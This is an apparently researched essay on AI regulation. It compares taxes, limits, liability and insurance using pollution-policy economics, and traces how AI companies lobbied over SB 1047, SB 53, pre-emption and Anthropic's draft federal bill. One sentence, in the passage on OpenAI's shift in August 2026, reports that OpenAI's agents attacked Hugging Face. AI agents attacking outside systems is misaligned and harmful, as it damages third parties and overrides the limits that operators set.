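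Suppose 100 factories must cut their pollution. A direct rule that requires each to install a $1 million scrubber and undergo a $10,000 inspection costs $101 million. A tax would achieve the same total cut for $70 million before monitoring costs, because factories that can cut cheaply would cut more. If monitoring equipment costs $400,000 per factory, the tax costs $110 million and the direct rule is better. If the equipment later falls to $100,000, the tax costs $80 million and is better. Grossman and Cole argue that the right instrument can change in this way as technology improves.

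Hahn found that measurement mattered a lot in practice. In the 1980s, American refineries could trade rights to put lead in petrol. If the limit was 1.1 grams per gallon, a refinery that made 100 gallons received rights to 110 grams and could sell any it didn't use. In 1985 more than half of the refineries took part, and about 15% of the rights changed hands, compared with well below 1% in the country's main air pollution programme. Hahn says lead trading succeeded because regulators could easily monitor lead and everyone had already agreed to phase it out.

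French and German authorities mostly based water pollution charges on the pollution they expected from each kind of firm, not on measured discharges, so a factory that cleaned up its waste might get the same bill as before. The Dutch measured the discharges of larger polluters and charged much more, about $17 per person in 1983, compared with $6 in Germany and $2 in France. Dutch pollution fell by about 62% between 1969 and 1980, and a statistical study that Hahn cites attributes part of that drop to the charges. Dutch firms also needed permits, so the charges weren't the only pressure on them.

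Expected harm from AI is harder to measure than compute, which supports some direct rules over a price on harm. An inspector can check whether a developer requires two people to approve any copy of its weights, or whether it ran a particular test before release. These checks take far less judgement than auditing an "acceptable" level of risk.

They don't solve the problem of auditing the rule itself. The 1977 scrubber requirement was easy to inspect, but it still protected eastern coal companies from competitors that sold cleaner coal.

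### Lobbying over taxes and permits

Companies lobby over prices too. German industry at first opposed a national water pollution charge, according to Hahn. When it lost, it lobbied over how the government would calculate the charge and when the charge would start. The compute levy would invite similar lobbying. A company that trains many small experimental models would want the levy to cover only final training runs, while one that rents foreign data centres would want it to cover only domestic chips.

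Tradable permits create another opportunity, because someone has to decide who gets them. The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, limits carbon dioxide by requiring power stations and factories to hand over an allowance for each ton they emit. In its first phase, governments gave away more than 95% of the allowances. In 2008, the system covered sectors that produced only about half of the EU's carbon dioxide emissions.

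Free allowances can be very profitable. Suppose a power company receives a million free allowances and the market price is €20. Whenever it burns coal, it uses up allowances it could have sold, so it adds their value to the price of electricity. Its customers may pay up to €20 million for allowances that cost the company nothing. Goulder and Parry report that many firms made windfall profits in the first phase. They also cite studies of American permit systems in which giving away less than 30% of permits was generally enough to prevent firms from losing money. Those studies assumed modest cuts in pollution, and deeper cuts would require more compensation.

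The European case supports a limited version of the argument for prices. Governments still gave industry something valuable under the market, but anyone could calculate its value by multiplying the number of free allowances by their price. The windfall profits were partly why planners put more emphasis on auctions in later phases. A similar favour in a technical standard might have gone unnoticed for years.

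A tax also raises money, and people lobby over how to spend it. The Superfund law, which taxed chemicals to pay for clean-ups, required at least 400 clean-up sites, about one for each congressional district. Every state had to have its worst site on the list, even if that site posed little risk compared with sites elsewhere. An auditor who looked only at the tax would have missed these requirements. A rule audit of an AI levy would likewise have to examine how the revenue was spent, particularly if part of it paid for subsidised computing.

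### Prices, limits and rare disasters

A government can control a harmful activity by setting its price or by limiting its quantity. If the government knew exactly how much cutting back would cost firms, either method would give the same result. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government doesn't know.

Suppose each unit of pollution does $50 of harm, and a regulator expects that removing the first unit costs about $1, the 50th $50 and so on, but the true cost could be $20 higher or lower for every unit. A $50 tax is better than a rule requiring firms to remove 50 units, because the tax leads them to remove the right amount whether costs turn out high (30 units) or low (70 units). Under the rule, when costs are high, firms pay up to $70 to prevent $50 of harm, and society loses $200 in total (half of 20 × 20). When costs are low, firms remove 20 units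 too few, and society loses the same amount.

Now suppose pollution is harmless up to a certain level and disastrous beyond it, and firms must remove 50 units to stay within that level. The limit prevents disaster whatever the costs, but the $50 tax fails if costs are high, because firms then remove only 30 units.

In Weitzman's general result, whether a tax or a limit is better depends on two slopes. Let *c* be how steeply the cost of removing another unit rises, *b* how steeply the harm from another unit rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about costs. If both slopes are constant, the expected advantage of the tax is σ²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²). In the first example, *c* is 1, *b* is 0 and σ² is 400, so the advantage is $200, as before. When harm rises more steeply than cost, the advantage is negative and the limit is better.

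Some harm from AI probably rises gradually with use. If chatbots make fraud slightly cheaper, each additional use adds a little harm, and a price on use could suit this kind of harm. A model that lets many people make a pandemic virus is closer to the disaster in the second example, which favours a firm limit on releasing it. A limit on compute would be less reliable, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to build such a model.

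Rare disasters are also hard to price. The right tax on a training run would equal the probability that it causes a catastrophe multiplied by the damage. If the damage is $10 trillion, a probability of 1 in a million gives a tax of $10 million, and 1 in 10,000 gives $1 billion. It is hard to learn from experience which probability is right, because even at 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 training runs would pass without a catastrophe.

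Whoever chooses the probability therefore sets the tax. A company that persuaded the government to use the lower figure would cut its tax bill by 99%, and someone auditing the rule would have almost no data to challenge that choice. The rate would be stated in money, but the reasoning behind it would be as hard to audit as the word "acceptable".

### Price instruments proposed for AI

Some proposals avoid this problem by taxing something that companies already measure. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Dario Amodei suggested that the government might take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. He was concerned about job losses, not catastrophic risk. This revenue is easy to verify for a company that sells access to a chatbot, but harder for one that builds a model into a search engine or an office program, because someone has to decide how much of the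 income comes from AI. A developer that gives its model away would owe nothing, even if the model were dangerous.

A 3% tax would cost a developer with $50 billion in AI revenue $1.5 billion a year, far more than the $400,000 levy in the earlier example. But the tax, like the levy, would not fall if the developer made its model safer.

Under liability, courts measure harm after it happens, so nobody has to estimate in advance how likely it is, and a safer developer can expect to pay less. But a court has to decide who caused the harm, which may be difficult when one company trained the model, another modified it and a criminal used it. Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. A developer with $50 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay for at most 5% of it.

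In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. In a simple version, if a model causes $10 million in damage and the jury finds there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would have caused $1 trillion, the developer pays an extra $1 billion. If the jury decides the chance was 1 in 100,000, the extra payment is only $10 million. The court would have the facts of a real incident, which is an improvement on setting a tax in advance, but it would still have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen.

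Weil also proposed compulsory insurance. An insurer has to estimate the risk before it sets a premium, and it loses money if its estimate is too low, so it is a better judge than a bank rating its own loans or an auditor whose client wants a clean report. Compliance would also be simple to audit, since the government would only need to check whether the developer had a policy, how much it covered and what it excluded.

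An insurance premium reflects risk only up to the policy's coverage limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the law requires $1 billion of cover. The insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year, while the expected damage to society is $100 million, so the developer would pay for only a thousandth of the risk. Companies would have good reason to lobby for a low limit and broad exclusions, and a rule auditor should check those terms first.

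Insurers may also refuse to sell cover if they can't estimate the risk. Superfund could make any company that had contributed waste to a site pay for the entire clean-up, even if its share was small. Yandle says private insurance against environmental liability collapsed because insurers couldn't predict when a client would have to pay for someone else's waste. Large firms could cover their own losses, which gave them an advantage over small ones. He gives little evidence to rule out other causes of the collapse. But an AI law that made every company in the supply chain liable for the whole harm would give insurers the same difficulty. If the law also required insurance, a small developer that couldn't find an insurer would have to close.

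## Whether AI companies seek stricter or weaker rules

Some critics think the largest AI companies want rules that would force small developers to close, as compulsory insurance could. Others accuse the same companies of working to keep rules weak. Outsiders can't observe motives, but each accusation implies that a company would support certain bills and oppose certain clauses.

A company that wants barriers to entry can be expected to back costly rules that apply to smaller rivals, and to oppose exemptions for them. A company that wants weak rules should prefer voluntary or vague duties, and resist liability and enforcement. Some people who run these companies may also sincerely fear what they are building, and those who do should support rules that reduce the danger even if their own company pays most of the cost.

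| Issue | If the company wants barriers | If it wants weak rules | If it fears the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly duties | Supports them if rivals suffer more | Opposes them | Supports those that reduce danger |
| Exemptions for small firms | Opposes them | Accepts them | Accepts them unless small firms build dangerous models |
| Liability and enforcement | Accepts them if rivals are less able to bear them | Opposes them | Supports them if it trusts the enforcer |
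| A national law that overrides state laws | Supports it if it is strict | Supports it if it is weaker than state laws | Supports it only if it is at least as strong |

All three motives can lead a company to call for a national AI law, so the call itself is weak evidence of what the company wants. Its positions on exemptions and enforcement are more informative. So are its positions on bills that might pass, because a company can praise a law that no legislature is considering with little risk of having to follow it.

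### Licences in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside him, preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Leach studied six hearings, starting with this one, and found that witnesses used their accounts of AI's past and future to portray other forms of governance as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

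Licensing can keep competitors out, as it did under Stigler's airline board. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies and open-source projects. Six days later, OpenAI publicly proposed exempting projects below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits. This would have exempted most start-ups, but any newcomer with enough money to challenge OpenAI's best model would still have needed a licence.

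OpenAI had asked for less regulation in Europe, where legislators were close to agreeing on a law. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in September 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company also objected to an amendment that could have classed text and image generators as high-risk if people might mistake their output for human work. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so OpenAI's contribution may have been small.

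OpenAI seems to have wanted strict rules for powerful future models and light ones for products it was already selling. It might have taken this position because it feared only future models, or because it wanted to avoid costs now and was willing to promise to obey a licensing agency that was still a distant prospect. A desire to create barriers for competitors explains the position less well, because OpenAI opposed the high-risk duties, which would also have burdened smaller European developers.

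### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a better test because both houses of the legislature passed it, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute to train, so it would have applied to hardly any start-ups. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. If a violation led to serious harm, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones.

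| Company | Main interest | Position in 2024 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sells access to its own frontier models | Opposed | Washington should regulate frontier AI, and a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers away |
| Anthropic | Sells access to its own frontier models | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious approval | The amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
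| Meta | Publishes models for others to use and modify | Opposed | Liability for what others did with its models would discourage open release |
| xAI | Was trying to catch up with the leading developers | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill | Governments should regulate AI like other products that may endanger the public |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Invest in start-ups | Opposed | The bill would burden start-ups and open-source developers |

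OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, though they could easily have afforded to comply. If they had wanted a costly law to hold back poorer competitors, they could have supported the bill and asked the legislature to remove the $100 million test. Senator Wiener replied to OpenAI that its letter did not criticise any provision, and that moving engineers out of California would not exempt it because the law would apply to any company doing business there.

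Anthropic's letter of July 2024 asked the legislature to drop the proposed state agency for frontier models and bar the attorney general from suing before any harm occurred. The amendments of 15 August abolished the agency and limited lawsuits before harm to cases of imminent danger. They also removed criminal penalties and lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Wiener said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. The published letter, the matching amendments and Wiener's explanation are together much better evidence of influence than anything on record for the last amendments to SB 53.

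Anthropic, the developer best known for its concern about safety, asked for weaker enforcement in this bill, as a company seeking weak rules would. But it later told the governor that the bill was probably worth having, while its largest competitors wanted a veto. A company that cared only about its own legal costs had no reason to do that, though Anthropic may have expected its reputation to benefit.

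Meta's objection shows why a company's business model matters as much as its size. Unlike a developer that sells access through its own servers, one that publishes its model's weights can't cut off a dangerous customer. Under SB 1047, it would also have stayed responsible for versions that others fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The same duty therefore burdens an open-model company more. Its investors and the start-ups that build on its models share its interest in avoiding such duties, which helps explain why venture capital firms fought a bill that would have exempted nearly all the companies they fund.

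Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which protected start-ups, but Newsom argued that this limit could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. No large developer responded to the veto by proposing a broader bill.

### Pre-emption of state laws

After the veto, much of the industry turned to pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. That spring, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to do the same. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium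 as too blunt and proposed a federal transparency law.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025, and a later attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the technology industry welcomed the order.

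Support for the moratorium is the clearest evidence in this record that large companies wanted weaker rules, because it would have removed state laws without replacing them with a federal standard. The companies' stated concern about a patchwork of state rules is still a serious one. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that such a patchwork could disrupt innovation. If compliance cost $100,000 a year in each state, it would cost $5 million a year in all 50, which would hurt a small company far more than a large one. A large company that wanted barriers to entry should therefore have favored the patchwork.

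By 2026 the argument was over what Congress would offer in return for pre-emption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its frontier rules applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They later split the draft into separate bills, and on 23 July they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties vary with the developer's size.

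Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists would also have agreed at this stage, but they would have disagreed over details such as who appoints the auditor and whether states can require more.

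OpenAI's public position shifted considerably toward stricter regulation that summer. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national regulation. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, says OpenAI also reversed its opposition to California safety bills. The attack may have changed minds inside the company, but it also made binding rules more likely regardless of OpenAI's position, and a company that expects regulation benefits from helping to write it. OpenAI's request to California would have placed a new monitoring duty on OpenAI itself, which makes it stronger evidence of support for stricter rules than a general call for a law.

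### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had given a few congressional offices its own draft of a federal safety law. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier developers and report imminent risks within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

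Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. SB 53 uses nearly the same numbers to define the risks that developers must plan for, but those risks don't have to be imminent.

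| Proposal | Main duties | Power to punish or stop a developer | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | No state rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Safety plans, incident reports, independent audits | Government can halt dangerous models | Uniform national standards |
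| Anthropic's draft (October) | Testing, public reports, registered evaluators | Court order in cases of imminent catastrophe | Overrides some state laws, including SB 53 |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because the draft gave the government little power to write further rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency. He thought the draft improved on that bill by giving auditors continuing roles and better access to information. The blogger thezvi was harsher, concluding in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

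Bullock also suggested that a company might fear AI and still want to limit emergency powers because it doesn't trust the officials who would hold them, a motive that fits none of the usual accounts. Anthropic had reason for such distrust. The Pentagon had banned it in February, and in June the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But distrust of this administration does not explain why the draft would override California's law.

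In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had argued since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He pointed out that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved liability under state common law, and he noted that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill without pre-emption. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic would revise the pre-emption provision and reconsider the risk thresholds. The leaked draft still shows what Anthropic was prepared to accept before anyone outside Congress could object.

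Anthropic's draft bill does not look like an attempt to burden start-ups. It turns a framework that the company published in June into legislation, and that framework would cover only developers of very large models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that a covered developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The budget test would cover a well-funded newcomer with no sales, which is the kind of newcomer most likely to threaten Anthropic. That kind is also the most likely to build a dangerous model, so someone who feared AI would want the same test.

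A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner for pre-release testing and voluntary incident reporting, as well as an AI Kill Switch Act in the House. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

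Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by the start of December. A federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place would be a useful test of what companies want. Those that want weak rules and those that only want uniform rules would both have reason to dislike it, but the second group should be more likely to offer a stricter federal standard in exchange for uniformity.

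### The case that safety rules protect incumbents

The venture investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument in a June 2023 essay. He applied Yandle's term "bootleggers" to some AI chief executives, who he said would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. His firm invested in such start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was publishing its models.

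In October 2025, David Sacks, another venture investor who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He also blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Anthropic replied that it had supported the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, which protects small companies, and that many start-ups were its customers. It had endorsed the bill that September but said it would prefer a federal law, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

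Gregory Dickinson makes a more general version of the argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that a badly designed technology law concentrates its benefits on a few well-organised companies and spreads its costs across everyone else, so the companies lobby harder and the law gradually comes to favour them. He would rely mostly on general law, such as contract and liability for harm. Companies would then have fewer special rules to shape, but courts applying general law usually act after someone has been hurt.

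Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law. In September 2026, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei had just called for slower AI development and asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that competitors could hold certain conversations about safety. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

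Ferguson was right to consider an agreement among developers together with a law. If the three leading developers agree to slow down, the companies behind them get time to catch up, so the agreement alone does little to hold back competitors. If a law also forces those companies to slow down, the leaders keep their lead and spend less on research, much as under the output quota that Buchanan and Tullock described. Someone who feared a race would also want such a law, since a slowdown that binds only the most cautious companies might achieve little.

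Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Antitrust officials from both major parties were also sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who both thought existing law was sufficient.

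These officials answer only part of Amodei's request. A 2014 government statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, and by analogy AI developers could warn each other about an attack or a dangerous flaw. As Mondaq notes, the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI company) that month, alleging that the slowdown was an illegal agreement. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to change the law.

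Ferguson has interests of his own, as he is a vice chair of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, and the president has promised not to hinder the industry. In July the FTC argued in a proposed policy that federal rules could override conflicting state requirements on AI, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*. Ferguson's earlier remarks also weaken the claim that incumbents are becoming hard to challenge. In August he called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw the larger danger in chips, power and construction.

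Chip makers and their customers want different rules. Nvidia sells to nearly every developer, so any rule that reduces training hurts its business, whichever developer wins. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. That month, after he had lobbied for months, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Anthropic has supported tight export controls, which limit what Chinese competitors can build. Someone who feared an AI race with China would support them as well, so Anthropic's position doesn't show whether it is motivated by commercial interest or by that fear. The companies' differing positions show that the industry has no single view, and The Business Times' *How Silicon Valley brought its AI fight to Washington* (2026) makes the same point about export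 rules.

### The FTC inquiry

The FTC is also investigating some of the companies that Ferguson criticised. It opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry also covers METR, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026).

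This inquiry will probably not settle whether companies use safety rules to exclude rivals, because it concerns risks to consumers. The FTC's 2024 study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers was about competition. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency has not said whether it found any violation. The documents could still provide evidence of companies' motives. Internal emails showing that a company considered a safeguard unnecessary while asking Congress to require it of everyone would support the claim that it sought to exclude rivals, as similar evidence did in the boiler-part case. Emails showing that executives privately feared their own models would support the opposite conclusion.

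Anthropic told investors in its October filing for a planned stock-market listing that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. If calling for regulation attracts investigations, companies that do it anyway are a little more believable. However, the inquiry also covers OpenAI, and both companies had disclosed incidents that would justify one, so it may not be a response to Anthropic's calls for regulation.

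### How large the barrier could be

The main weakness of the charge that AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors is that the laws they have supported mostly exempt small firms. Complying also costs little compared with competing at the frontier. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, spending $5 million on tests, audits and reports adds 0.5% to its costs, which won't stop a company that can raise the $1 billion.

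Delay could hurt a new developer more than paperwork. Suppose the developer spends $50 million a month and has one model to sell. A review that delays release by two months costs it $100 million, twenty times the compliance bill, and might exhaust its funds. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits. On the barrier account, incumbents should therefore favour a rule that requires approval before release and sets no deadline for the regulator. Altman's licensing idea could have worked this way. The laws in California and New York don't require approval, and Anthropic's draft would let a developer release a model unless a court stopped it.

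Rules written for large companies can also spread to smaller ones. The White House Accord calls for controls that its signatories largely have already, and suggests that such controls may later belong in law. AI Central argues that the signatories have in effect written rules they already meet, while smaller and open-model developers would have to pay to catch up. That would be true of a law without a size threshold. The argument is still a prediction, which can be checked against the first bill that tries to make the accord a legal duty.

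Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more that regulatory capture would leave AI with weak regulation or none than that it would produce strict rules that protect incumbents. The record since then mostly supports them. Companies opposed SB 1047, sought a moratorium on state laws and got reporting duties narrowed in New York. None of them campaigned to remove an exemption for small firms. The exceptions are limited. Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious approval and endorsed SB 53, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for some binding duties that would fall mainly on themselves.

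People inside an AI company can also be sincerely worried about safety while its policy staff negotiate for lighter enforcement, and each group may believe that it is helping. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that safety work can itself help companies avoid or weaken regulation. Some protective technologies help companies avoid existing law. For example, a company might train a model on synthetic data and claim that privacy rules no longer apply because the data describe no real person. Yew and Judge argue that other practices, including evaluations and alignment techniques, can steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. These practices can have such effects even if no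 one planned them. Even an evaluation that finds a real danger may lead a legislature to conclude that it doesn't need to require evaluations.
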